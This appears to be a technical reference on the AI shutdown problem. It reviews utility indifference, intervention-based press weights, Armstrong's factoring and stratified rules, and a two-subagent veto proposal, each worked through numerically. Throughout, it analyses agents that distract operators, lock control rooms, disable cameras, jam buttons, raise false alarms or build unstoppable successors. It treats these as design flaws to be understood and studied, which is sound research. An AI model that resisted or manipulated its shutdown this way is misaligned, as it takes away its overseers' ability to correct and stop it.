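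A commenter under *Double indifference is better indifference* called this use of intervention the only way they knew to deal with the problem. In their example, an agent receives between 1 and 10 units of resources, each number equally likely, and can then press a button that changes its product from paperclips to staples. The agent gives the pressed and unpressed states a weight of one half each. If it conditions on the button's state, it does best by pressing only when it has received 10 units. It then has an average of 10 units when it presses and 5 when it doesn't, so it expects 7.5 units when the true average is 5.5.

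The same discussion produced a way to achieve an intervention through ordinary conditioning. Each press triggers a random draw with a one-in-a-billion chance of making the button fail, and the agent chooses its policy on the assumption that the button will fail. Nothing in the world influences the draw, so the agent learns nothing about coins or resources by assuming its result. However, this agent gives no weight to a successful press, and one participant noted that it would bet at any odds that its goal will never change. Intervention stops the agent from managing the news, but the agent prepares for a shutdown only if the press weight is above zero.

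### The coin, the paperclip and the staple

An agent that sees warnings needs a policy, which states what it will do after each observation. The discussion of the rule extended it to policies:

v_π(π′) = Σ over b of P(B = b | π) × E[U(C) | do(B = b), π′],

where π is the policy the agent follows and π′ an alternative. A policy is optimal if it is a best reply to itself, as before.

A participant then tested the rule on a very small world. A fair coin lands, the agent sees it and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and the button is pressed if and only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip pays α if there is a press, a staple pays β if there is none, and anything else pays nothing. With α = 2 and β = 1, the four possible policies compare like this:

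| Policy | Score under the rule | Real expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always make a paperclip | 1 | 1 |
| Always make a staple | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Paperclip on heads, staple on tails | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Staple on heads, paperclip on tails | 0.75 | 0 |

The press weight is 1/2 whatever the agent does. An agent that follows the coin makes a paperclip half the time, and this stays true under do(press) because the intervention doesn't change the coin. Its score is 1/2 × (2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 0.75. Always making a paperclip scores higher, so the agent ignores the coin and does that. Following the coin is the best policy and doing the opposite is the worst, but both score 0.75. If α and β were equal, all four policies would tie, and the agent could follow the coin but would have no reason to.

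One reply was that the rule is meant to do this. The coin matters only through its effect on the button, and the agent is supposed to ignore effects through the button, so it ignores the coin. The participant who made up the example answered that the rule does not meet the further goal of reacting to the channel without influencing it. They imagined a well-built AI that takes signs of an approaching shutdown as a reason to doubt its goal and starts to shut down safely. They also recalled Taylor mentioning a version that reacts to precursors but is not reflectively consistent.

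The reply is correct about the goal Taylor and Olah set out to formalize, but as a design for shutdown, the rule removes more than it has to. The agent in this world can't influence the button, so the button needs no protection, and an ordinary expected-utility maximizer would follow the coin and earn 1.5. Setting the button by intervention cuts its link to the agent's action, as intended, but also its link to the coin. In a real shutdown, the operators' alarm takes the place of the coin.

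### The rule in the running example

An agent that always continues has a true press probability of 0.1 per shift, so its press weight is 0.1, and its three actions score:

- Continue: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7
- Distract the operator: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−20) = 6.1
- Wind down: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4

These numbers are the same whether or not the operator is walking, so always continuing is a best reply to itself. It is the only one, because no policy in the example raises the chance of a press above 0.1. The agent keeps working as the operator crosses the room, even though its actual expected score is then −17.

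If operators walked to the button in one shift out of four instead of one in ten, the press weight would be about 0.23, above the 1/6 at which winding down becomes better than continuing. Because the agent treats each shift as an average one, it would wind down in every shift, including the three out of four in which nobody was coming.

In other respects the agent does what its designers want. It won't distract the operator, and it wouldn't give up any points to lock the control room, because the press weight stays fixed when it considers the lock. Unlike the agent with the full correction, it also cares about halting safely. Before the shift, it would give up as much as 2 points to install a device that reduced the damage of a mid-task halt from −20 to 0.

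*Stop buttons and causal graphs*, an independent reinvention of the idea, makes the same point with an AI that must repair a broken circuit breaker before its stop button will work. If the AI's model of the world fixes the button at "not pressed", the AI considers the repair a waste of time. The author instead cuts the button off from its causes and gives it an even chance of being pressed. The AI is then willing to give up a little to repair the breaker, or to find out whether somebody has pressed the button. The author notes that this AI would ignore a human hand moving towards the button and switch off only when it saw the press. It also wouldn't avoid stepping on a button that someone had left on the floor.

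The author later marked the design as obsolete because the AI makes the wrong side bets on whether somebody will press the button. Taylor and Olah's more accurate press weight helps only until the agent sees a warning. Suppose the agent is offered a bet once the operator is walking, and the bet pays 1 point if there is no press and costs 5 if there is one. With a press weight of 0.1, the bet looks worth 0.4 points, but the real chance of a press is now 0.9, so its expected value is −4.4.

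Arbital raises the related worry that an agent reasoning this way may give the actual world a very low probability, because it can't use the real correlation between the button and everything else. In the running example, a walk followed by a press happens in 9% of shifts, but an agent that treats the two as independent gives the combination a probability of 1%.

### Ten steps, and a corrected equilibrium

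Taylor and Olah also tried a longer game. At each of ten steps, the agent can shut down permanently, make a paperclip, press the shutdown button or destroy the button. A human presses the button once the agent has made eight paperclips, unless the agent has destroyed it, and the agent can see when the button is pressed. The score is the number of paperclips if the button is never pressed, and the number of steps the agent spends shut down if it is.

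The simple policies fail for the same reasons as in the shorter game. An agent that makes a paperclip in every step gets its button pressed and scores 0, when it could have shut down from the start. An agent that destroys the button first scores 9, but it could have made ten paperclips with the button held at "not pressed". Taylor and Olah suggested making seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, then shutting down. This makes the press weight 1/2 and the expected score 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 5, which they thought was the best available.

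A commenter found a better reply. The agent makes eight paperclips and then looks at the button. If the button has been pressed, the agent shuts down for the last two steps. Otherwise, it makes two more paperclips. Against a press weight of 1/2, this policy scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so the suggested mixture isn't a solution.

The commenters then worked out one that is. With press weight p, working until it sees a press scores 10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p, and shutting down at the start scores 10p. The two are equal when p = 5/9. The agent therefore works with probability 5/9 and shuts down at the start with probability 4/9. If it works, the human presses the button after the eighth paperclip. Under the rule, the agent scores 50/9, or about 5.6. Its real average is 10/9, because it earns 2 points when it works and nothing when it doesn't.

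Taylor and Olah also worried that their rule allowed the agent to keep making paperclips after a press, and they couldn't find a reflectively stable rule that prevented it. The corrected solution resolves this because its agent stops as soon as it sees the press. But the agent can't use its warning, so it chooses at random between working and idling even though it knows that an eighth paperclip will bring the human to the button.

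### Soares's earlier version

Interventions had entered the discussion two years earlier, in the comments on *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*, the post in which Soares (2014), writing as So8res, announced the *Corrigibility* paper. Karl and lackofcheese tried to repair the paper's correction. Karl proposed that the agent choose its first action as if it would keep maximizing U_N even after the button was pressed. The agent then has no reason to want the button pressed after bad news, because the bad news still counts.

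The other commenter generalized this to a fixed press weight p. Whatever the agent observes, its score includes how well it could do under U_N, with weight 1 − p, and under U_S, with weight p. Its second action affects only the part that matches the button's actual state, so the agent shuts down after a press. Its first action affects both parts, so the agent has a reason to keep shutdown possible.

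Soares rewrote the proposal with interventions:

- Without a press, U = U_N + E[U_S | do(press)].
- With a press, U = U_S + E[U_N | do(no press)].

The formula no longer needs a press weight because a designer can get the same effect by scaling U_S. If U_S counts one ninth as much as U_N, the agent ranks the actions in the running example exactly as it would with a press weight of 0.1, and it still ignores the walking operator. Soares thought the function seemed to meet all the desiderata in the paper, but he expected it to have undesirable properties that nobody had noticed yet.

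The coin toss with the arm shows one such property. If the coin lands heads, nobody presses the button and the agent counts its 10 utils. If it lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent counts E[U_N | do(no press)], which is 5 because it averages over both ways the coin could have landed. The toss is worth 7.5 with the arm and 5 without it, so the agent still builds the arm. The commenter's formula avoids this because it evaluates U_N on what the agent actually observed, which gives zero after tails.

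Stuart Armstrong found another problem. Suppose a press is certain, and someone offers the agent a deal in which it gives up 1 util of U_N and gets 2 back if there is no press. Soares separated the observation into a variable P, which records whether there was a press, and everything else the agent sees, including the humans at the button. The intervention sets only P. If the 2 utils depend on what the humans physically do, the agent refuses, because under do(P = no press) it still expects them to press the button. If the 2 utils depend on P itself, the agent calculates a net gain of 1 under do(P = no press) and accepts, although it is certain to lose 1. Soares agreed that someone could exploit the agent this way, by promising it great things in a world that will never exist. The obvious repair is to make the agent believe that P has no effect on anything else, but he thought this would be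 very hard to set up.

### The claim that the narrow problem is solved

About a decade after these exchanges, *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* presented the switch between two utility functions as an unsolved problem. The post reproduces an argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that one clever repair after another fails. One repair makes the AI act as if nobody could ever press the button, so it terrifies its user into pressing it after every setback, so that setbacks coincide with presses.

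A commenter under the post replied that utility indifference, with a known tweak to stop the agent from managing the news, fully solves the "narrow problem" of switching without giving the AI an incentive to control the button. In the commenter's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for every minute left until midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When somebody presses it, a device records Bob's location and adjusts his pay so that his expected reward stays the same. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

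This answers the argument about setbacks. If traffic delays Bob by a quarter of an hour, frightening Alice into pressing the button won't win back the £15, because the device takes the traffic into account. Holtman makes the same repair by calculating the compensation from the state of the world at the moment of the press. But the post also requires the AI to install the same button in any robots it builds, and Bob has no reason to spend any time on that.

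Bob has no reason to act on a warning either. The commenter says that, when it comes to preparation in general, Bob won't give up even one second for a route that passes close to both places. Suppose he sees Alice's thumb moving towards the button and puts the chance of a press at 0.9. A detour would take him a minute further from the bridge but ten minutes nearer the cathedral, saving 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9 minutes of walking on average. But if she presses, the device bases his pay on his distance from the *bridge*, so the detour costs him £1 whether she presses or not, and he keeps to the direct route.

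## Updating the chance of a press but holding it fixed across actions

An agent using the Taylor and Olah rule keeps working while the operator crosses the room, because its press weight is an average over all shifts. Stuart Armstrong proposed an alternative in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, posted no later than 7 April 2016. His agent bases its press weight on all its evidence so far, and holds the weight fixed only while it compares its current options. It raises the weight when it sees the operator walking, and none of its options can lower it.

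### A second policy that supplies the weight

Let e be the agent's evidence, B the state of the button, a a possible action and u the score. An ordinary maximizer gives each action the value

Σ over b of P(B = b | a, e) × E[u | B = b, a, e].

Armstrong replaces the first factor with P(B = b | e), which isn't conditioned on the action. In a causal diagram, this removes the arrow from the action to the button.

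The chance of a press depends on what the agent does, so P(B = b | e) needs some assumption about its behavior. The rule therefore uses two policies. The agent optimizes one, and the other, the supplying policy, is used only to calculate the press weight. *Games for factoring out variables*, Armstrong's follow-up of 28 April 2016, makes the second policy explicit. If the supplying policy takes action a′ with probability R′(a′), the weight on state b is the sum of R′(a′) × P(B = b | a′) over all actions a′. Taylor and Olah's rule also has two policies, but requires them to be the same.

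A comment under the first note extends the rule to an agent that acts many times. At each step, the agent conditions on everything it has done and seen, and calculates the press weight as if it were going to pick its next action at random, with equal chances. It then chooses the action that scores best with that weight. The weight therefore reflects its past actions but not the one it is considering. If it has just done something that might provoke a press, it will look at the button, though it may not have expected to before it acted.

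The commenter wondered what would happen if such an agent typed a message bit by bit, each time treating the chance of a press as independent of the next bit. The agent would never choose a bit for its effect on the reader. But after typing half of an alarming message, it would give more weight to a press and choose the remaining bits accordingly.

### The rule in a single choice

Armstrong's formula conditions on the button's state, but the table below sets the state by intervention, which avoids a flaw described later in this section. The arithmetic for the running example is again original to this reference.

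| Action | Without the sign (weight 1/90) | With the sign (weight 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 9.67 | −17 |
| Wind down | 5.93 | 0.6 |
| Distract the operator | 8.68 | −17.1 |

The agent winds down if it sees the sign and continues otherwise, which is the intended policy. Under the plain switch between utilities, distraction was worth 6.1 because it cut the chance of a press from 0.9 to 0.1. Here the weight stays at 0.9 whatever the agent does next, so distraction only makes it lose a point of work in the cases without a press.

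The agent also turns down the bet that the Taylor and Olah agent accepted once the operator was walking, because with a weight of 0.9 this agent correctly values the bet at −4.4.

### Whose behavior should supply the weight?

The weight of 0.9 assumes that the supplying policy never distracts the operator. If the policy instead picks each of the three actions equally often, the weight after the sign is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.63. Winding down is then worth 2.2, continuing −9 and distracting about −9.4, so the agent still winds down. If the policy always distracts the operator, the weight is 0.1 and the agent continues. The agent switches from winding down to continuing when the policy distracts the operator in more than 11 cases out of 12, so the assumption can be quite wrong without changing what the agent does.

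A commenter objected that a policy unlike the agent's own may be a poor guide to the real chance of a press, as with the agent that never checks the button because the policy used to calculate that chance would never provoke a press. The same commenter pointed out that this policy has to cover the entire rest of the game, because a press may come many steps later and depend on everything in between. Assuming random behavior for one step might do little harm, but over a thousand steps, random behavior would give the operators very different reasons to press than competent work would.

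The commenter proposed combining the two rules, so that the agent updates on its evidence and takes the weight from its own policy. In the running example, this leaves one solution after the sign. Distraction scores below continuing at any weight, so the agent never distracts. The true chance of a press is then 0.9, and at that weight the agent winds down. Another suggestion was to use a separate policy that predicts the agent's behavior reasonably well. The commenter speculated that an oracle AI, which only answers questions, might help keep a somewhat weaker AI safe in this way.

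An accurate weight doesn't make the rule's choices good by ordinary standards. *Games for factoring out variables* has an example with three actions. The first two each lose the agent W points, where W can be arbitrarily large, and the third loses it 1 point. But each of the first two would earn W + 1 points if the ignored variable were in the state that the other one brings about. An agent that treats the variable as independent of its choice always prefers one of the first two actions to the third, and loses W points instead of 1. Changing the supplying policy only changes which of those two actions looks better.

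### Paying not to see the sign

The rule's more serious fault appears when the agent can plan ahead. A commenter worried that the rule isn't reflectively stable. At an early step, the agent has a certain press weight and models the button's state as if that weight alone determined it. The agent may therefore want to turn itself into one that keeps that weight permanently instead of updating it on new evidence. In the discussion of Taylor and Olah's rule, a participant likewise remembered Taylor describing a version that reacts to precursors but isn't reflectively consistent.

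The running example puts a price on this. Before the shift, the press weight is 0.1. The agent expects to see the operator walk in one shift out of ten, and it knows that it will then raise the weight to 0.9 and wind down. But from its present standpoint the walk is irrelevant, since an intervention on the button leaves the chance of a walk at 0.1 either way. With a weight of 0.1, continuing is worth 7 and winding down 5.4. The agent therefore regards its later winding down as a mistake that will cost it 1.6 points with probability 0.1. It values the shift at

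0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 5.4 = 6.84,

and it could have 7 if it never updated. It would give up as much as 0.16 of a point to disable the updating. By ordinary expected utility, the wanted policy is worth 8.76 and always continuing is worth 7, so the agent would be paying to lose 1.76 points.

The successive weights average 0.1, as they should, so the problem isn't that they disagree. An ordinary maximizer takes into account that nine in ten presses will fall in shifts with a walk, when it will already have wound down. But before the shift, Armstrong's agent spreads the presses evenly over all shifts, so by its estimate, winding down in the shifts with a walk protects it no better than winding down at random.

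The agent could also prevent the "mistake" without rewriting its own code, by turning off the camera that shows the corridor or locking the control room so that the operator never walks. It would sacrifice up to 0.16 to do either. It could also jam the button before the shift. Its later self conditions on past actions, so it would know that a walk no longer led to a press and would carry on working. By its own reckoning, the agent gains nothing from lowering the chance of a press. It wants to stop itself from reacting, and the simplest way may be to remove what it would react to. The agent doesn't act *because* the chance of shutdown changes, so in that sense it isn't influencing the shutdown, but locking the control room still keeps the operators out.

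With the plain switch, the agent would give up about 0.9 of a point to lock the room if it couldn't distract the operator later, so the motive here is weaker. The agent can also have a motive to make a press more likely. Suppose operators walked to the button in one shift out of four. Before the shift, the press weight would be about 0.23, which makes continuing worth 3 and winding down worth 4.6. The agent would then regard continuing as a mistake, but would expect to continue in the three shifts out of four when no operator walked, so it would value the shift at 3.4 on average. If it could get an operator to walk every time, say by raising a false alarm, it would always wind down and would value the shift at 4.6. It would give up as much as 1.2 points to raise the alarm, which would increase the true chance of a press from 0.23 to 0.9.

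A designer could avoid the conflict between the agent's earlier and later selves by choosing its whole policy in advance, using one weight throughout. But this is the Taylor and Olah rule for policies, which ignores the sign.

### Paying the agent to accept its later estimates

*Double indifference is better indifference*, which Armstrong had posted by 4 May 2016, describes a similar incentive in agents that are compensated for a change of goal. Such an agent is indifferent to whether the change happens. But if it knows that a change is coming, it can increase its compensation by altering the part of itself that estimates probabilities. It will have to rely on the altered estimates afterwards, which limits the damage, but Armstrong thought it could still distort them slightly.

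Armstrong proposed a second layer of compensation. When the agent switches to a new estimator, a further adjustment cancels whatever it would gain or lose through its future compensation. The adjustment doesn't cancel the other effects of the switch, because a more accurate estimator is worth having for its own sake. He also proved that the agent doesn't need the second layer if its successive estimators are unbiased in sequence, which means roughly that, by each estimator's own estimate, the next will agree with it on average.

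That result doesn't carry over to the running example, where the press weights agree on average but the agent still wants to freeze them. The idea of compensating the agent does carry over. A designer could give the agent 1.6 points whenever the sign appears, which is exactly what it expects to lose by winding down. The agent would then value the shift at 7 with or without the updating, and would give up no points to lock the control room or to keep the camera running. The compensation removes the agent's motive to suppress the sign without giving it a motive to look for the sign, but the designer has to recompute the amount whenever the agent's prospects change.

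### The improbability drive

So far, the intervention on the button has been an addition to Armstrong's rule. Three years after the note appeared, a commenter showed that without the intervention, the agent can again use the trick with the coin and the arm. The agent enters a lottery and arranges for a press if it doesn't win. Its press weight stays the same, and it wins in every case without a press. In the other cases, the prize has no value under a shutdown utility that rewards only a safe halt.

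This trick is known as an infinite improbability drive, after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. It works on any rule that fixes the press weight and then conditions on the button. Arbital's agent with the constant press weight of 25% follows the simplest such rule, "naive utility mixing", which values an action a at

0.75 × E[U_N | a, no press] + 0.25 × E[U_S | a, press],

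whatever the true chance of a press.

The plain switch between utilities has a different problem. If an asteroid is approaching and its impact matters less under U_S than under U_N, an agent with the plain switch tries to cause a press so that U_S applies. With fixed proportions, the agent can't gain from making a press more likely, and the asteroid keeps its full weight of 0.75 under U_N. Arbital counts this as progress. But the agent can still make the press coincide with the impact, so that the impact falls in the cases where U_S applies.

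Updating the weight adds another oddity. Suppose the ticket has one chance in a million, and the agent starts with a press weight of 0.1. Before it builds the device, the agent acts as if it had a 90% chance of the prize. One step later, the device is part of the agent's past, so the agent conditions on the device and concludes that a press is almost certain. It then winds down, having spent its resources on a ticket and a device that it now considers nearly worthless.

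A commenter under *An impossibility proof relevant to the shutdown problem* proposed combining the fixed proportions with the intervention, and called the result causal utility mixing. The designers choose the two weights based on how worried they initially are about having to shut the agent down. The agent keeps these weights over many steps, then switches to one utility function once the state of the button is certain. The commenter thought this handled the asteroid case, but left open whether the agent would keep such a rule if it could modify itself. Constant weights at least prevent the agent's earlier and later selves from disagreeing about the sign, but only because the agent doesn't adjust the weights in response to it.

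### What the intervention leaves unsolved

*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, posted on 26 May 2016, examines agents of this kind by building the intervention into the world. A hidden mechanism randomly blocks the button with a very small probability, presses it with the same probability, and otherwise does nothing. The agent scores only the two rare cases, using U_N if the mechanism blocks the button and U_S if the mechanism presses it. Pushing or guarding the button makes no difference in either case, so the agent does neither. It gathers resources before the moment of the press and puts off important decisions until afterwards, when it will know which utility function to maximize.

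The first problem is that the agent takes bad bets, as it does under the Taylor and Olah rule, because in the two cases that count the button's state has nothing to do with what the humans want or do. Updating the press weight protects the agent only from bets offered after the sign. Suppose that before the shift it can take a bet that loses 20 points if the operator walks and a press follows, and otherwise gains 1 point. The agent still gives a walk followed by a press a probability of 1%, when the true probability is 9%, so it values the bet at 0.79 points, although the bet loses 0.89 on average. Once the operator starts walking, the agent values the same bet at −17.9 and would give up almost that many points to get out of it.

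The second problem is how humans react when the button fails. If they press it and nothing happens, they will try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs, the post's example. Half of the agent's calculation concerns a world where pushing the button has no effect, which gives the agent a reason to prevent the humans from resisting, perhaps by manipulating them psychologically. The post's author thought that telling people not to use bombs after a failed press was a brittle and unrealistic solution.

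Updating helps here. After the sign, an agent with a constant press weight of 0.1 puts 0.9 on the world without a press, where nine times out of ten the operator is pushing a button that doesn't work. These frustrated operators get a weight of 0.81 in the agent's decision, compared with only 0.09 if the agent updates its press weight to 0.9. But if the button works properly, such operators don't exist, and any effort to pacify them is aimed at real people.

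The post attributes both problems to the agent ignoring almost all of the actual probability, which gives it strange beliefs about how the button and the humans are related. The author would have preferred a solution without counterfactuals, but was unsure that one existed.

### Asking what the humans would have decided

In a later attempt, *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, Armstrong based the press weight on what the humans would have decided if the agent had taken some default action. In the cases where they would have pressed the button, the agent scores its real action by U_S, and in the others by U_N. What the humans actually decide doesn't affect the scoring.

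He tests this on a lottery. Humans will choose between two utility functions, u and v, with equal probability, and the agent holds a ticket with a 0.1 chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the agent can use the money to raise the chosen function to 1. Otherwise u stays at 0 and v at 0.5. The agent could also force the humans to choose u exactly when the ticket wins. Under one form of compensation, which gives the agent as much utility after a choice of v as it would have expected after a choice of u, the agent values forcing the choice at 1. Under another, which compensates the agent for each change in the probabilities, it values this at 0.75.

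Under the new rule, leaving the humans alone is worth 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.325, and the trick is worth 0.3. The trick is worth less because, when the ticket wins and the humans would have chosen v, it makes the agent spend the money on u, but the rule still scores that case by v.

The rule also does well in the running example. Suppose the default is to keep working and leave the operator alone, and U_S scores uninterrupted work at −20, the same as a halt in mid-task. After the sign, a press would have followed with probability 0.9, so distracting the operator is worth −17.1 and the agent winds down instead. Before the shift, the agent values the wanted policy at 8.76, as an ordinary maximizer does, because the rule keeps the connection between the walk and the press. Locking the control room would be worth only 7, because the agent would miss the warning and work through the shifts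 in which the humans would have stopped it. The agent therefore has a reason to protect the sign and to pay for a camera.

The agent wants to learn what the humans would have chosen, but has no particular wish to keep the button they use to choose. Armstrong acknowledged that the agent isn't reflectively stable, though he thought that compensation could make it so. A commenter pointed out the consequence for shutdown. Suppose that patient humans never shut down an AI that does nothing, and impatient humans do. An agent whose default is to do nothing tries to find out which kind of humans it has, and shuts down only for the impatient ones. If patient humans press the button because of something the agent did, the agent may ignore them. If its default were ordinary work, the agent would respond to presses prompted by that work, but the presses that matter most may come after it has done something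 else.

Armstrong soon found behavior he hadn't intended, which he described in *The non indifferent behaviour of stratified indifference*. In an example with two coins, the first decides whether the humans choose u or v, and the second decides which of the two functions will score 1 and which 0. By default, the coins fall so that the chosen function always scores 0. The agent can't affect how either coin falls when taken alone, but it can reverse the connection between them so that the chosen function always scores 1. It does this if the first coin lands before the second. Armstrong thought this sensible, because the agent waits until the humans' choice is clear, even if they haven't officially made it, and then serves that choice. But the behavior didn't seem to him to fit within indifference. An agent that winds down when it sees the operator walking likewise acts on a decision before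 anyone has carried it out.

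## Two subagents with vetoes: the Wentworth and Lorell proposal

Every rule so far has one agent weigh the two utility functions against each other. John Wentworth and David Lorell divide the agent in two instead. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), an informal post about a two-step model much like the one in *Corrigibility*, the AI contains two subagents, each of which maximizes its own expected utility:

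- The first maximizes E[U_N | do(button unpressed), observations].
- The second maximizes E[U_S | do(button pressed), observations].

Because of the interventions, the first subagent plans as if the button will stay unpressed whatever anyone does, and the second plans as if it will be pressed whatever anyone does.

Each subagent has a veto. If the two don't agree on an action, the AI takes a default action. They can negotiate and sign binding contracts. Wentworth and Lorell assume that neither subagent likes the default best, because a subagent that did would veto everything else.

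Wentworth and Lorell wanted an AI that responds to its shutdown button, doesn't manipulate whether the button is pressed, and builds only successors that behave the same way. As they understood it, this combination had given the Machine Intelligence Research Institute the most trouble.

### The three claims

The first claim is that the subagents will bet all their influence over the AI on whether the button is pressed. The first subagent promises to obey the second if it is pressed, and the second promises to obey the first if it is not. Each is certain of winning, so each thinks it is giving up nothing. Once the button's state is known, the winner controls the AI, which therefore follows U_S after a press and U_N otherwise.

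The losing subagent then has to keep working in a world it had ruled out. A commenter asked how a subagent could reason in that position. According to the reply, every agent that plans by intervention has this oddity, because the do() is part of its planning, not its beliefs. The reply also included the caveat that nobody in the exchange had fully worked out what this means for the subagents.

The second claim is that whatever the AI does before the button's state is known must be at least as good as the default for *both* subagents. Building a successor that maximizes only U_N would probably be worse than the default under U_S, so the second subagent would veto it. The proposal relies on this veto to deal with the construction machinery that the agent in *Corrigibility* had no reason to make stoppable. In the comments on the post, one participant cited Holtman's correction as an existing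 solution, and the person who replied doubted that it prevents unstoppable successors.

The third claim is that the AI won't manipulate the button, because neither subagent believes anything can affect it. Wentworth and Lorell are least confident in this claim. They think bets with outside agents, whose models of the button are accurate, might still give the AI some reason to interfere.

### Why the vetoes aren't enough by themselves

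An earlier post, *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, explains what would go wrong if the subagents had accurate beliefs about the button, even though they could still veto each other's attempts to control it. It starts from the premise that a well-behaved agent spends resources to turn a poor outcome without a press, A1, into a better one, A2, but won't spend anything to exchange either of them for an outcome with a press, B. The agent can't be indifferent between B and each of the other two, because A1 and A2 would then be equally good. Its preferences must therefore have a gap, in which B ranks neither above nor below A1 and A2, and not level with both.

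Two subagents with vetoes have such a gap, because one of them objects to any simple exchange between A and B. But they can agree on a combination of exchanges. Suppose that, out of 100 shifts, 50 would end in a press and 50 in A1. The AI causes a press in ten of the A1 shifts and prevents a press in ten of the other shifts, where it then achieves A2. There are still 50 presses, but ten shifts now end in the good outcome A2 instead of the poor outcome A1. The first subagent gains and the second loses nothing, so neither uses its veto, even though the AI has overruled its operators twenty times.

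With the interventions in place, the first subagent expects no presses in any of the hundred shifts and the second expects one in every shift, so neither expects to gain from moving presses between shifts.

### The subagents in the running example

The running example needs a default action, so suppose it is a clumsy emergency stop, worth 4 points if the button is not pressed and −5 if it is. Each subagent considers only its own column of payoffs in the table.

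| Action | First subagent | Second subagent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | −5 | Taken if they disagree |
| Continue | 10 | −20 | The second vetoes it |
| Wind down | 6 | 0 | Both accept it |
| Distract the operator | 9 | −20 | The second vetoes it |

Winding down is the only option that neither subagent vetoes. This is true whether or not the operator is walking, because a walk changes neither column. So the AI leaves the operator alone and is always ready for a press, but it also winds down in the nine shifts out of ten when nobody is coming.

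The subagents can do better with a contract that lets the AI continue some of the time, for example only when the sign appears. Both expect a walk with probability 0.1, so this contract is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 to the first subagent and 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 0 = −2 to the second. Both values beat the default, so neither subagent vetoes the contract. The AI would then keep working in exactly the shifts when the operator is coming to stop it, and halt safely in the others.

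| Contract | First subagent | Second subagent | Real average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wind down | 6 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Continue only with the sign | 6.4 | −2 | 3.64 |
| Continue in one in nine of the shifts without the sign | 6.4 | −2 | 5.77 |
| Continue in every shift without the sign (the wanted policy) | 9.6 | −18 | 8.76 |

The second and third contracts are worth the same to both subagents, since each has the AI continue in a tenth of all shifts. The subagents use the walk only to pick that tenth at random. The third contract is better by more than 2 points a shift under the designers' scoring, but neither subagent has reason to prefer it. Although they disagree completely about the button, they agree about the walk, so neither can gain by betting on the sign. The wanted policy fails because the second subagent expects a press in every shift, including the quiet ones. If the default were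 worth −18 or less to the second subagent, the wanted policy would pass, but so would winding down in a random tenth of shifts.

More generally, if the AI continues in a fraction f of shifts, the contract is worth 6 + 4f to the first subagent and −20f to the second. The second vetoes any contract worth less than −5 to it, so f can't exceed a quarter. The default sets this limit regardless of the danger, so it would still be a quarter if operators walked to the button in half of all shifts.

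The AI prepares for shutdown in a general way. When f is a quarter, the first subagent gets 7 points. A device that cut the damage of a mid-task halt from −20 to 0 would let the AI continue in every shift without a veto, so the first subagent would give up to 3 points for it. The agent under the Taylor and Olah rule, with its press weight of 0.1, would give up 2.

An exchange about the proposal helps explain this behavior. A commenter suspected that the combined AI can't be an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. The reply was that two such subagents should add up to a maximizer of some kind, but its probability for the button would mostly reflect their relative bargaining power rather than the evidence. In this report's terms, bargaining power sets the press weight. Seeing operators walk toward the button doesn't change that weight, so the AI treats warnings much as an agent with a constant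 press weight does.

### More than one chance to press

To handle more time steps, *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* adds more subagents, one for each time at which the button could first be pressed and one for the case where it is never pressed. The subagent for time T maximizes U_S under an intervention that leaves the button unpressed before T and presses it at T. The subagent for the never-pressed case maximizes U_N under an intervention that leaves the button unpressed throughout. Wentworth and Lorell expect the same arguments to apply, with the same shortcomings.

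The additional subagents matter because a contract between only two can leave later presses unprotected. A commenter described a successor that checks the button once, in the first round, and then forever serves whichever subagent won that round. If the first subagent wins, the successor has no further use for the button and will eventually destroy it. Another commenter replied that the two-subagent model has only one chance to press, so it wasn't meant to cover this case. In the longer version, the subagent that expects the button to be pressed in round five has a reason to veto such a successor.

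Wentworth and Lorell also suggest extending the design beyond shutdown by giving each possible sequence of instructions its own subagent. A commenter objected that the number of vetoes would grow exponentially. Ten yes-or-no instructions have 1,024 possible sequences, and if each subagent had an independent 1% chance of vetoing a plan, the plan would have about a 1 in 30,000 chance of avoiding every veto. The commenter thought the design might still work for shutdown alone. Another participant expected the design to be manageable even in continuous time, because subagents for neighboring moments want nearly the same things, but thought it would probably lose its guarantee against manipulating people.

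### Betting against people who know better

The first objection in the comments under the post was that this AI will bet heavily that the button's state is unrelated to whether a human presses it, so anyone who knows they are related can win money from it.

In the running example, an outsider might offer the AI the following bet before the shift, in points that count for both subagents:

- The AI receives 10 if the operator walks and no press follows, and 1 if a press comes without a walk.
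- It pays 8 if the operator walks and a press follows, and 1 if there is neither a walk nor a press.

The first subagent is certain there will be no press and values the bet at 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1. The second is certain there will be a press and values it at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1. Both accept, and the AI loses points in 98% of shifts, for an average loss of 1.5 points per shift. The same mistake leads to bad bets under the Taylor and Olah rule. Here either subagent could veto the bet, but neither does because both make the mistake.

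The reply accepted the objection but argued that the flaw needn't be fatal because corrigible agents will probably be inefficient in some ways, although nothing shows that this particular inefficiency is unavoidable. It suggested adding a third subagent with the original, accurate model of the world. This subagent wouldn't care what the AI does and would only try to make money on the AI's internal betting markets, which should pull the AI's overall probabilities towards the truth. The reply left open whether this subagent would also bring back the motive to influence the button, and offered no good argument either way.

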